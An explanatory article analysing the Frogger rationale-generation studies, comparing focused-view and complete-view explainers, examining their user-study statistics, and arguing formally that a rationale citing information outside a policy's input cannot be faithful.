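# Focused-view and complete-view explanation generators: should a rationale use the same information as the policy?

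## What are focused-view and complete-view rationale generators?

A rationale generator is a model that explains an AI agent's actions in everyday language, as a person might if they had taken the same actions. When it is separate from the model that acts, as it often is, its designers have to choose whether to show it only the part of the world that the agent uses to decide (a focused view) or everything there is to see (a complete view). Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) introduced the two names in *Automated Rationale Generation* and built one generator of each kind for the arcade game Frogger. In Frogger, the player steers a frog across lanes of traffic and then across a river, hopping from log to log, and loses if the frog gets hit by a vehicle or ends up in the water.

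In one example, the frog is on the road and steps to the right. The focused-view generator produced a rationale about cars "to the left and in front of me", which the frog had to avoid by going right. For the same move, the complete-view generator produced "I moved right to be more centered", with the further reason that this left more time to react to a car from either side.

Both sound like something a player would say. The first is about cars next to the frog, while the second is about the frog's position on the road and cars that may not have arrived yet. Suppose the agent's input is a small patch of the board around the frog. It includes the nearby cars but may leave out much of the rest of the road. Should the model that explains the agent use the same patch or the whole board?

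### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, defines a state as a complete description of the world. In Frogger, the state is the full board at one moment, including the frog and every car, truck and log. An observation is a partial description, such as one that covers only the squares within three steps of the frog. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it receives. A crude Frogger policy would be "go up if the square ahead is free, otherwise step right". A learned policy might be a large table of numbers or a neural network.

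OpenAI also warns that writers in the field often use the symbol for the state where they should use the symbol for the observation. An agent without access to the state can only act on its observation. The habit is harmless for most purposes, but here it would hide the important difference between the state and the observation. *An Empirical Comparison of Neural Architectures for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the two.

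In that 2015 paper, the observation is o = f(s), where s is the state and f reduces it to what the agent receives. The policy π(o) depends only on the observation. In the same notation, a focused-view generator produces its sentence from o and the action a, and a complete-view generator produces it from s and a.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Suppose the crude policy above sends the frog to the right. "The square ahead was taken" is faithful because that is the condition in the rule. "I wanted more time to react" may well convince a spectator, so it is plausible, but it is unfaithful because the rule doesn't involve reaction time.

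To show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about another model's decisions. They argue that plausibility dominates in such a system and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Both Frogger generators fit this description. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

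*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still sorts the evaluation of explanations under the same two headings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. This is much less of a problem for a Frogger policy that consists of a written rule or a table of numbers, because investigators can read it.

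### Why "rationale" and not "explanation"

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, who did the Frogger work, first used the blunter term "rationalization". *Rationalization* (2017) held that an explanation implies an accurate account of how the agent decided, whereas a rationalization resembles what a person would most likely say if they were controlling the agent. The idea was based on how people ordinarily talk about their actions. They do not always have conscious access to their reasons, and when pressed they come up with something plausible on the spot. Listeners still accept such accounts as some insight into the speaker's mind.

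By 2019 the team had switched from "rationalization" to "rationale". "Rationalization" can suggest making excuses, and the team wanted a term that puts the agency with the person who receives and interprets the sentence. It kept "explanation" as the broader term, which covers any form, including a display of a system's internal data. A rationale is always in natural language and does not literally expose the system's workings.

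Ehsan and colleagues write that rationale generation is fast, "sacrificing an accurate view of agent decision-making for real ...", and that people who need a deeper or more technical account may have to add other tools. In return, someone with no training in machine learning gets a sentence they can follow while the agent is still acting. That trade is reasonable for a game companion but harder to accept when the person wants to find out why a robot failed.

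The definition of a rationale softened slightly between 2018 and 2019. In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (2018), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues wrote that rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process". The 2019 version changed this to "do not necessarily reveal", although the network and the two views are the same in both papers. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, took the stricter reading, telling Communications of the ACM that the rationales justify the selected actions and do not attempt to explain the underlying decision process.

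### From players' speech to a training set

The 2017 system learned from partly artificial text. Twelve people recorded themselves playing Frogger and thinking aloud, which yielded 225 action-utterance pairs. From these the team wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable sentence for a given board, action and resulting board, and trained a translation network on its output. Each test sentence came from a known rule, so the team could mark the network's sentences right or wrong, after setting aside those that resembled nothing in the grammar. On three maps with different amounts of traffic, the network scored between 69% and 80%, while always choosing the most common rule scored between 17% and 20%. These scores measure agreement with the grammar rather than faithfulness, because the scoring did not involve the agent's own reasons.

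A grammar takes a lot of work to write, so in the 2018 paper the team dropped it and trained on what players had said. Without a rule behind each sentence, they no longer had known correct answers to check the output against, so they had human judges assess it.

To collect the new material, Ehsan and colleagues built a version of Frogger that records players' explanations of their moves. After a short tutorial, the player makes a move, the game pauses, and the microphone switches on. The pause lasts 10 seconds by default, but the player can take more or less time. The player explains the move aloud, and speech-to-text software produces a transcript that the player can correct straight away. In a pretest with 14 players, the team noticed that people often repeated a move for the same reason as before, so they added a button that reuses the last rationale.

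When the game is over, the player steps through a replay of every move and can edit any rationale a second time. The pause and the review are both meant to match each utterance to the right move on the right board. With a continuous recording, someone would have to work out afterwards which sentence belonged to which move.

Sixty people recruited online spent an average of about 36 minutes each producing over 2,000 samples in total. The researchers left all corrections to the players and did not clean the data by hand. Some uncorrected errors seem to have carried over into the generated rationales. One complete-view rationale about crossing the river includes "make sure that the laws are aligned", where "laws" is almost certainly a mistranscription of "logs".

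### From a board to a sentence

In Communications of the ACM, Ehsan compared the generator's task to translating French into English, with the agent's internal state as the source language. This "internal state" is the game board as a sequence of symbols, one for each object or piece of scenery on the grid, followed by the frog's position, the most recent action and the number of lives left. It doesn't include how the agent weighed its options. The agent has already chosen the action, and the generator produces words that suit it.

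An encoder-decoder network translates the input into a rationale. The encoder reads the input symbol by symbol and condenses it into a list of numbers. The decoder uses that list to generate the rationale one word at a time, with each word depending on the ones before it.

A whole board is hard to fit into a single list of numbers, so the decoder also has an attention mechanism. For each word, attention lets the decoder use the individual input symbols again and give some more weight than others. For example, when the next word is "truck", the squares that hold the truck can count for more than an empty lane. The network learns these weights from the players' examples. The weights show which squares affect the wording, and these may differ from the squares that affected the move.

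The encoder and decoder are both recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward from each item in a sequence to the next. Ehsan and colleagues built them from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of the summary to keep and how much to overwrite, because they had little training data. The summary is 256 numbers long, and training ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The 2018 paper also reports an input size of 261 symbols, an input vocabulary of 491 distinct symbols and an output vocabulary of 1,104 words, which makes two thousand examples a small set for learning to connect the two vocabularies.

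The method can be used with any agent whose states and actions can be written as a sequence, regardless of how the agent works. This makes the generator easy to attach to other systems. It also means that two agents that make the same move on the same board for quite different reasons would give the generator the same input.

### The two views

The focused view has its origin in an agent that learned Frogger by tabular Q-learning. This method keeps a table with a row for each situation the agent can tell apart and a column for each possible move. An entry Q(o, a) estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it makes move a on observation o and plays as well as it can from then on. After every move the agent adjusts the entry it has just used:

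Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is taken over the moves a′ available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.1, the entry for "up" is 0, and the frog goes up and is hit by a truck, which ends the game with a reward of −100. There is no next move to value, so the entry falls to −10. After a few more collisions, "up" will rank below the safer moves in that row. After training, the agent looks up the row for its current observation and makes the move with the highest entry.

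A faithful explanation of such an agent is easy to give but of little use to most people. In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues gave the example "the action had the highest Q value given this state". A longer explanation would describe the accidents and successes that produced the value, but a spectator doesn't want to hear that either. This is much of the reason for writing rationales instead.

A small window helps because the agent usually has to meet a situation several times before that situation's row in the table is useful, and hardly any two moments on a full board are identical. If the agent receives only the squares near the frog, a truck at the far edge no longer turns a familiar situation into a new one. Ehsan and colleagues found by experiment that a tabular Q-learning agent learns to play effectively with a limited window, and they thought it natural to give the rationale generator the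 same window.

The focused-view configuration therefore uses a 7×7 window around the frog. The authors judged that this is typically enough context both to play the game optimally and to produce a relevant explanation of the current move. They expected the restriction to push the network towards short, local rationales about the next step. However, the generator's input may not exactly match the agent's. The generator appears to receive the frog's position and remaining lives under both configurations, and it is unclear from the published description whether the Q-learning agent received them too.

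The Q-learning agent was used to justify the window, but human players made the moves that people later judged in the user studies.

A narrow window limits which rationales the network can learn, so the researchers asked whether the generator "should use the same information that the underlying black box reasoner needs", or whether extra information would help even though it makes the generator's task harder. To find out, they used the complete-view configuration, which takes the entire board as input. They expected it to favour long-term planning and the broader context.

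The complete-view generator also adds noise during training, giving each square of the grid a 20% chance of being replaced by a dummy value. The noise is meant to force the network to generalise, make it less likely to pick up accidental correlations, and give all parts of the screen an equal chance of influencing the text. If the 261 symbols in the 2018 paper describe the full board, as seems likely, the noise replaces about fifty squares at a time, roughly as many as the focused view contains.

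The two generators therefore differ in both the extent of the view and the presence of noise. Neither paper reports a full-board network without noise or a windowed network with noise, so a difference between the generators' rationales cannot be attributed to the wider view alone. Both networks learned from the same players' sentences, and those players could see the whole board.

In the published examples, the focused-view and complete-view rationales are similar in scope on the road but differ on the river. For a move up the road, the focused-view rationale is that the path ahead was clear and therefore safe, and the complete-view rationale is that the frog moved up while making sure a truck would not hit it. For a move to the left on the river, the focused-view rationale covers only a jump onto the next log, while the complete-view rationale covers logs that will not arrive in time and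 a plan to jump off if the current log drifts to the right of the screen. For a move back down, the focused-view rationale is the danger of falling off, while the complete-view rationale is that the middle log is late and three logs need to line up before the frog jumps.

The lengths follow the same pattern. On the road, the two kinds of rationale are about equally long, at 22 words each for the step to the right and 17 and 18 for the move up. On the river, the complete-view rationales are nearly three times as long, at 37 words against 13 and 34 against 12. Four pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the wider view changes the text most when a move depends on what will happen a few steps later. People who compared the two kinds directly preferred the complete-view rationales by about three to one, according to Georgia Tech, where most of the team worked.

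## How did people judge the two kinds of rationale?

The three-to-one preference comes from one of two user studies that Ehsan and colleagues published in 2019. In the perception study, each participant rated rationales from only one of the generators, alongside human-written and random ones. In the preference study, new participants chose between focused-view and complete-view rationales shown side by side.

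In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) look back on the 2017 system, which had only a focused view. Fifty-three people watched three agents explain their actions in different styles and ranked their satisfaction with each. The generated rationales ranked highest, and participants' comments helped the team decide what to ask about in the perception study.

### Ratings next to human and random rationales

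The perception study had 128 participants in two groups of 64, recruited through TurkPrime, a service for running studies with online crowd workers. Almost all lived in the United States, and their average age was about 37. A session took about 49 minutes.

Each person watched five videos, each showing the frog making one move, with three rationales for that move on the screen. One rationale came from the focused-view generator for one group and from the complete-view generator for the other. Another was the "exemplary" rationale, which three researchers had agreed was the best of the players' recorded explanations for that move. The third was picked at random from all the players' explanations, so it was usually about a different situation. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that beating the random rationale is a low bar. A generator can do it by producing sentences that fit the move.

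Participants rated their agreement with four statements about every rationale, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree": the rationale gave them confidence in the character's ability to do its task (confidence), it looked like the work of a human (human-likeness), it adequately justified the action (adequate justification), and it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did (understandability). Each person gave twelve ratings per video, sixty in total, and had to explain them in their own words. The researchers stopped at five videos because people in a pretest became noticeably tired beyond that.

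People rated both generators' rationales above the random ones on all four statements (b = 1.90, t(252) = 8.09, p < .001). The estimated size of the difference is b, t is that size relative to its uncertainty, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. People rated the exemplary human rationales higher still. In 2018, Ehsan and colleagues described the generated rationales as close to matching the human ones, and Georgia Tech called them "a close second".

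The complete-view rationales also received higher ratings than the focused-view ones (t(1530) = 8.33, p < .001). The main effect of group was not significant (χ²(1) = 0.070, p = .79), but this is not evidence that the two generators did equally well, because the main effect compares each group's average rating across all rationales, including the human and random ones. The generated rationales scored higher in the complete-view group than in the focused-view group, while the human ones scored lower, and these differences can cancel out in the average.

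The researchers were surprised by the lower scores for the human rationales, since both groups had read the same human sentences about the same moves. They think people rated the three rationales relative to each other. If so, the ratings partly measure how a rationale compares with the others on the screen, and a human rationale looked less impressive next to a complete-view one.

It is hard to tell how large the drop was. Ehsan and colleagues report t(1530) = −32.12 for it, and a smaller gap between generated and human rationales for the complete view (p = .005). At face value these figures are inconsistent, because a drop that large, combined with higher scores for the generated rationales, should have made the narrowing of the gap far more significant than p = .005. The direction of the effect may well still be right.

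Ehsan and colleagues first published these results in 2018. They warned that comparing two separate groups was suggestive but could not prove any claim about the difference between the generators. They also thought that one style might suit some tasks or games better than others. In 2019 they published the same figures without the warning and ran the preference study to compare the generators directly.

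### What people looked for

The researchers sorted the free-text answers into themes until they agreed on five components that influenced the ratings.

| Component | Meaning | Ratings it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | Describes the relevant events on the board correctly | Confidence, adequate justification, understandability |
| Intelligibility | Is coherent and mostly free of errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
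| Awareness | Shows an understanding of the rules of the environment | Confidence, adequate justification |
| Relatability | Gives the reason in a way that the reader can identify with | Human-likeness, understandability |
| Strategic detail | Shows foresight and planning | Confidence, human-likeness |

Two of the components had mixed effects on human-likeness. Some participants took typing errors as a sign that a person had written the sentence, while others thought that only a person could write one without errors. Some thought planning ahead seemed human, while others found it rigid and computer-like.

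The designers expected the complete view to produce strategic detail. In this analysis, strategic detail raised people's confidence in the agent but was not among the components that influenced understandability. When people explained why a rationale had helped them understand a move, they mentioned whether it described the situation accurately and whether they would have given the same reason themselves. Many added that its length didn't matter.

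None of the five components is faithfulness. Contextual accuracy comes closest, but it concerns whether the rationale describes the board accurately. If a rationale says the frog moved to avoid a truck, a viewer can check the video for the truck but can't tell from it whether the truck influenced the move.

The quotations behind these themes illustrate the kinds of reasons people gave, but they are weaker evidence about which generator prompted which reason. Participants saw neutral letters instead of the generators' names, and the researchers put the names into the quotations afterwards. In the 2018 paper, participant 11 dismisses both the random and the exemplary rationale as irrelevant to the situation, but in the 2019 paper, the same participant dismisses only the random one. Participant 41's reason for preferring a focused-view rationale to the exemplary one also differs between the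 two papers. Participant 11 comments on both a complete-view and a focused-view rationale, although each person in this study saw only one generator's work. The numbering may have restarted in the second group, or a label may be wrong.

### The direct comparison

For the preference study, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 65 people who had not taken part in the perception study. Participants watched the same kind of videos, with the two generators' rationales labelled "System A" and "System B". The researchers asked them what the most important difference between the systems was, and which system gave them more confidence in the agent's ability to do its task. They also asked participants to imagine a companion robot and say which style of rationale they would want if it had just made a mistake, and which they would want if it had done something unexpected but not wrong.

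| Question | Chose focused view | Chose complete view | Share for complete view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 15 | 48 | 76% |
| Failure | 17 | 46 | 73% |
| Unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 | 71% |

All three preferences are statistically significant (p < .001 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired comparisons). Each row adds up to 63 of the 65 participants, and the published account does not explain the difference. Even if the other two had chosen the focused view every time, the narrowest majority for the complete view would still have been 45 to 20.

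Georgia Tech's press release slightly overstates the ratios for mistakes and unexpected behaviour, which it describes as a "3-to-1 margin". They were about 2.7 and 2.5 to one. The 3-to-1 figure does fit the confidence question.

Every participant named the level of detail and clarity as the main difference. They associated the complete view with planning and a grasp of the wider situation, and the focused view with the next move and easier reading. One wrote that the two differed in the "scope of events" they took into account. Ehsan and colleagues were pleased that people who knew nothing about the networks had described the difference as the designers intended. The most secure finding of the two studies is probably that ordinary readers can tell the two configurations' texts apart, and that the differences go in the expected direction.

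People who preferred the complete view often had a practical reason. One expected to catch mistakes early by knowing what the agent planned to do. Others wanted to trace a failure to the step that caused it, or to understand why a robot had surprised them. They would accept some bad grammar to get the extra detail.

About a quarter of the participants chose the focused view. Some thought it would be easier to find out what went wrong "by focusing on one step at a time". For a trivial move, some found a short rationale more reassuring than a long one. Another advantage was that people could follow the wording whatever their level of education. These reasons led Ehsan and colleagues to suggest that one agent could switch between the two generators.

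### Whose decisions were the rationales about?

The researchers took the moves from human players and fed them into the generators, but the participants thought they were judging an agent that explained its own moves. Some coverage obscured the fact that people had made the moves. Georgia Tech's press release described spectators watching an AI play Frogger. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) described the project's result as a Frogger-playing AI that gives a reason every time it moves.

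The user studies measured plausibility, but they could not measure faithfulness for either generator, because a human player made every move and there was no policy whose decisions a rationale could report correctly or incorrectly. Ehsan and Riedl write that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", and that they expected the complete view to draw on information that the algorithm does not consider. These claims are about how the generators relate to the Q-learning agent that inspired the window, and the user studies did not test them.

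Of the rationales on the screen, the exemplary one was the most likely to be faithful, because it may have been the explanation given by the player who made the move. Whether it was is not clear from the published method, because the researchers chose the exemplary rationale for its quality.

Many participants nevertheless hoped to learn how the agent reasoned. One preferred the complete view because it offered more insight into "the robot's thinking processes". Another wanted to find the problem in the robot's reasoning and fix it. Neither generator could help with that, because neither received any reasoning as input. Suppose a real Q-learning agent with a small window had moved back down the river, and the complete-view rationale was that three logs needed to line up. A developer who believed this might look for a flaw in how the agent plans around distant logs, even though its Q-table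 holds no information about them.

The videos probably showed the whole board. One participant praised the complete-view rationale for its understanding of "the entire field of play", and another complained that the random and focused-view rationales mentioned an object that wasn't there. Either comment would be hard to make after seeing only a small patch around the frog. According to Ehsan and Riedl, participants knew only what the video showed them, which did not include how far the agent could see.

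When a complete-view rationale mentioned a log far up the river, viewers could see the log and give the agent credit for noticing it. Some of them might have rated the same sentence lower if they had known that the agent's view ended three squares from the frog, which would have made the claim seem impossible. Nobody tested this, so the preference for the complete view came from people who had no reason to doubt that the agent saw what they saw.

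Joyce Chai, the computer scientist who stressed that the rationales do not attempt to explain the agent's decision process, still found the preference "interesting". Chai wrote in Communications of the ACM that it helps show what contextual information rationales should capture, especially for agents that make a sequence of decisions. This is a fair reading if the aim is a rationale that people like.

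### The view, the noise and the length

Even if we take the preference only as evidence of what people like, the added noise or the longer river rationales may explain it as much as the wider view does.

Ehsan has described the comparison mainly in terms of detail. In an interview with The Gradient, a digital magazine about AI, Ehsan recalled that the team could adjust the network to make Frogger "talk more in detail" or more briefly, and that the level of detail affected people's trust and confidence. On this account, the wider view made the rationales more detailed, and people might have liked detailed rationales just as much if they had been produced another way. That would fit *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), in which 82 people also preferred explanations with ample information about strategy.

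Training a focused-view generator to write longer rationales, or shortening the complete-view rationales to match the focused-view ones, could separate the effect of view from that of length. The perception study may already contain a partial answer, because participants rated each video separately and the two published pairs of rationales from the road are about equally long. If those pairs were in the study and the complete view kept its lead on them, length would not fully explain that lead. However, the published results do not break the ratings down by move.

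Another weakness is that people judged only five sentences from each generator, one for each of five moves. The moves were two steps up and one each down, left and right, which the researchers chose to cover the road, the river and a point of transition. That is a reasonable spread for five moves, but one odd or especially good rationale still makes up a fifth of the sentences judged from a generator. The significance tests give good grounds for expecting other people to judge these ten sentences in much the same way, but much weaker grounds for expecting the same result with ten new sentences from the same generators.

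The analysis probably didn't account for this. The tests have 1,530 degrees of freedom, just short of the 1,536 scores that 128 people would produce with one score for each of the three rationales on each of the four statements. The researchers seem to have averaged each person's ratings across the five videos before running the tests. If so, the tests treated the people, but not the moves, as a sample from a larger population.

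### More confidence in the same frog

In the preference study, the frog made the same moves under both systems. Yet 48 of the 63 people had more confidence in the agent's ability when they read the complete-view rationales. One explained that the agent with the focused-view rationales "thinks more simply and is prone to mistakes", although it made no more mistakes than the other.

The difference between the rationales came entirely from the generators, so people drew conclusions about an agent from text that carried no information about how any agent would play. They were not necessarily careless. Two agents can make the same five moves for different reasons and then behave quite differently on the next board. An agent that plans around distant logs may be safer than one that reacts to the nearest car, and someone who could trust the rationales would be right to take them as evidence of that.

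Riedl, who led the Georgia Tech team, told MIT Technology Review that "we've always known that people over-trust technology," and that this is especially true of AI systems. The article ends with the hope that explanations anyone can understand will counteract this over-trust. The confidence result gives some reason to worry that explanations could increase it instead, at least when the rationales do not depend on how the agent works.

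Ehsan told Communications of the ACM that people liked the comprehensive rationales because these offered information about choices the AI might make later in the game. An experimenter could easily test this by showing people a few moves with their rationales, presenting a new board, and asking what the agent will do next. That would have been more informative than the 2019 studies' questions, which only asked for opinions. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by contrast, participants had to predict after each episode whether the agent would go up or down.

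The questions about failure and surprise were further removed from behaviour, since they asked people to imagine a companion robot and say what they would want from it, without having to diagnose a failure. People may be wrong about what would help them.

### The authors' limitations and later work

Ehsan and colleagues list five limitations. Users cannot contest a rationale or ask for another one. The method of collecting explanations needs a game with natural pauses. Participants encountered the system only once, so some of the effect may have been novelty. It is unclear how much data a larger environment would require. Averaging the ratings gives all mistakes equal weight, although a mistake at a critical moment could reduce confidence far more than one at a harmless moment. They do not discuss the noise, the human players or the small number of moves as limitations.

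The 2019 paper by Ehsan and colleagues has more than 200 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, but nobody appears to have repeated its comparison of the focused and complete views, with or without the noise. Later researchers have used the method to study other questions.

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) adapted the translation approach to a pick-and-place robot. The study measured how accurately non-experts understood the robot's fault and chose a way to recover from it after reading an explanation. Explanations that included context led to better choices than those that covered only the action. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) extended this work and found that people did best when explanations included both the context and a history of the steps that had already succeeded, although this was not guaranteed to help everyone.

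This is better evidence for context than the Frogger studies provide, because people had to solve a problem and could get it wrong. However, these explanations described the cause of a particular failure, so their success supports adding context relevant to that failure. It does not show that an explainer should use everything in view.

The closest follow-up, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), comes from some of the original team. The researchers asked 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no background in AI to imagine being stranded on another planet, where robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch them food. This time a trained Q-learning agent produced the moves, which were the same for all three robots. One robot gave generated rationales, another only announced its action ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the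 agent's Q-values without labels. The researchers did not vary how much of the environment the rationale generator could see.

The AI students ranked the robot with rationales above both of the others on all five measures, including confidence and understandability. The participants without an AI background found it friendlier than the robot that announced its actions, but showed no significant preference between the two on the other four measures. The difference in confidence was far from significant (p = .362). A study of 83 people can miss a modest effect, and these participants were at most 25 years old, considerably younger than most of those in 2019. Even so, for people like the original audience, a bare statement of the action was a much harder baseline to beat than the random sentences that the Frogger rationales had beaten. Many of those sentences would have been plainly wrong for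 the move on the screen, whereas a statement of the action is at least correct.

The robot that displayed Q-values came last when Ehsan and colleagues pooled all the rankings. Its numbers were the only one of the three explanations taken directly from the values the agent used to choose its moves, but participants did not know what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to. The AI students still ranked it as more intelligent than the robot that announced its actions in plain English.

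## Can a rationale be faithful if it cites something the policy cannot see?

The Frogger studies could not show whether a complete-view rationale was faithful, but part of the answer follows from the policy's limited view. A policy that receives only a 7×7 window responds the same way to every board that looks the same through that window. A truck outside the window does not affect the move, so a rationale that gives that truck as the agent's reason is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

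A rationale that cites something the policy cannot see may still be faithful. An agent can have distant goals, and its training may have taught it about dangers that it cannot see when it chooses.

### The argument step by step

As before, s is the full board and o = f(s) is the part of it that the policy receives.

1. The policy chooses on the basis of o alone. If it involves chance, o settles the probability of each move, π(a | o).
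2. If two boards look the same through the window, so that f(s₁) = f(s₂), every move therefore has the same probability on both.
3. A fact about the present board can be a reason why the policy made one move rather than another only if there is some situation in which changing that fact alone would change the probability of a move.
4. Changing a fact outside the window leaves o as it was. By step 2, this never changes the probability of any move.
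5. So no fact outside the window can be a reason why the policy made this move rather than another.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses causal diagrams in which arrows called information links run from certain facts to the agent's decision. It defines a policy as a function of only those facts. If a frog can see only a small window, no information link runs from a truck outside that window to the frog's decision.

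The third step is the most open to dispute, but the condition it sets is deliberately weak. Suppose two cars block the frog's way, so that removing either one alone would not change the move. Each car can still be a reason, because removing it would change the move if the other were absent. A truck outside the window fails even this condition, because it would not change the move under any arrangement of the visible squares.

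Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness rely on a related assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. The assumption is open to doubt when the inputs are only similar, because a model might reach the same answer through different reasoning. But in the hidden truck case the policy's inputs are identical, so a fixed policy does the same computation both times, apart from any random draw at the end.

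### Two boards, one window

Suppose the frog is on the road and a truck is coming towards it from the left in the same lane. The truck is four squares away, and the window reaches only three. A second board is identical except that it has no truck. The two boards are equally likely, and the policy moves the frog up on both.

A complete-view generator might produce "I moved up to get out of the truck's way" for the first board and "I moved up because the path ahead was clear" for the second. These sentences are invented, but they resemble a pair that Ehsan and colleagues published for a move up the road, where only the complete-view rationale mentions a truck. They didn't publish the board, so the truck in their example may have been inside the window.

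Two quantities from information theory describe the difference between the policy and the generator. Let S be the board, O the window, A the move and R the reason the rationale gives. H is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

I(A; S | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | S, O) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

I(R; S | O, A) = H(R | O, A) − H(R | S, O, A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

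The first quantity is how much the move reveals about the board to someone who can already see the window. It is zero, because the frog goes up whether or not there is a truck. The second is how much the rationale reveals to someone who can see both the window and the move. It is one bit, because the rationale reveals whether there is a truck, and both answers are equally likely. The policy never had this information, so the generator took it from the board.

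I(A; S | O) is zero even if the frog doesn't always make the same move. If the policy goes up 80% of the time on this window and right 20% of the time, there are about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the move, but knowing about the truck doesn't reduce it.

The second quantity depends on how often the hidden part of the board varies as well as on how the generator uses it. If the truck were present on only one board in ten, the same generator would score about 0.47 bits instead of 1, although each rationale about the truck would be just as wrong.

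### What a reader would get wrong

Removing the truck does not change the frog's move. But someone who reads "I moved up to get out of the truck's way" will probably think that without the truck, the frog would have had less reason to leave the lane and might have stayed.

A more dangerous mistake is to conclude that the frog reacts to trucks four squares away. If a designer then adds trucks that cover four squares in a single move, someone relying on the rationale would expect the frog to dodge them. But such a truck is outside the policy's window until it hits the frog, so the policy cannot react to it in time. The focused-view rationale, "the path ahead was clear", would not have encouraged this expectation.

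Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that the worst case may be when the judge mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's real reasoning. In both examples, the reader is wrong about what the model responds to, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody relies on the model in a new situation.

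### Testing a rationale from outside the window

An investigator can test for unfaithful rationales by changing only what lies outside the policy's window, for example by adding a truck, and running the explainer on both versions of the board with the same move. If the explainer cites the truck as the agent's reason, the rationale is unfaithful.

Running the policy on both boards is also useful. If its probabilities differ, the policy receives something the investigator overlooked, such as the number of lives left. The investigator has to compare the reasons in the rationales, not just their wording, because "the way was free" and "the path was clear" give the same reason. If the generator picks its words partly at random, the investigator should compare many sentences from each board.

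A change in the stated reason does not always prove that a rationale is false. Suppose the policy moved up both because the square ahead was empty and because a visible car was approaching from the right. A complete-view generator might mention the empty square on one board and the car on the other because of something outside the window. Each rationale would name part of the real reason. The method would still fail Jacovi and Goldberg's strict criterion, but if faithfulness is a matter of degree, this is a much smaller fault than citing a truck that was not in the policy's input.

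A rationale can pass the test and still be unfaithful, because it can ignore everything outside the window but pick the wrong thing inside it. Giving the explainer the policy's own window may therefore not be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about their assumption in general, noting that one counterexample can disprove faithfulness but proving it could mean checking the entire range of inputs.

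The test does have the advantage that nobody has to rate how good a rationale is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using such ratings to measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only judge whether it is convincing.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested another kind of explanation, the saliency map, by editing a game. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. In 11 papers about game-playing and similar agents, they found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of these proposed what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

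Atrey and colleagues then used versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game state directly. One was Amidar, which is similar to Pac-Man. They tested an impression they had formed from watching the game, that the maps highlighted enemies more strongly when the enemies were close to the player. The highlighting barely changed when they moved the enemies nearer or further away.

The outside-the-window test must avoid "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something relevant besides the intended target. For example, removing a truck must not also shift a car that the policy can see.

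### What if the agent remembers the truck?

A truck outside the window now may have been inside it two moves ago. If the agent has a memory, the truck can still affect its move, so the rationale "I was avoiding the truck" may be faithful.

The argument still holds if o stands for everything the policy uses, including what it has retained from earlier moves. If two situations match in both the current window and the memory, the policy still gives each move the same probability in one as in the other. A truck that the agent saw earlier and remembers no longer counts as hidden, so a rationale can faithfully cite it as a reason, but still can't cite a truck the agent has never seen.

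The tabular Q-learning agent that inspired the focused view cannot take into account a truck that has left the window unless its observation includes some record of the past. Ehsan and colleagues call Frogger a "simple Markovian environment", meaning that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for what happens next. This is true of the full board but may not be true of the window, so a frog with a small window could benefit from remembering a truck that a frog with the full view would see.

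If an agent has memory, the investigator should give two copies of it the same memory before comparing the boards. Making one change after another in a single game would mix their effects. Atrey and colleagues expected their method to work badly for repeated interventions on agents with recurrent networks, because such networks can memorise what has happened.

### Clues inside the window

Things outside the window can also affect what the policy sees inside it. Suppose slow trucks in some version of the game caused cars to bunch up behind them. A policy that sees only the cars might learn to move up whenever they bunch. In ordinary play, removing the truck would let the cars spread out, and the frog would then behave differently, so the truck would be a cause of the move even though the policy cannot see it.

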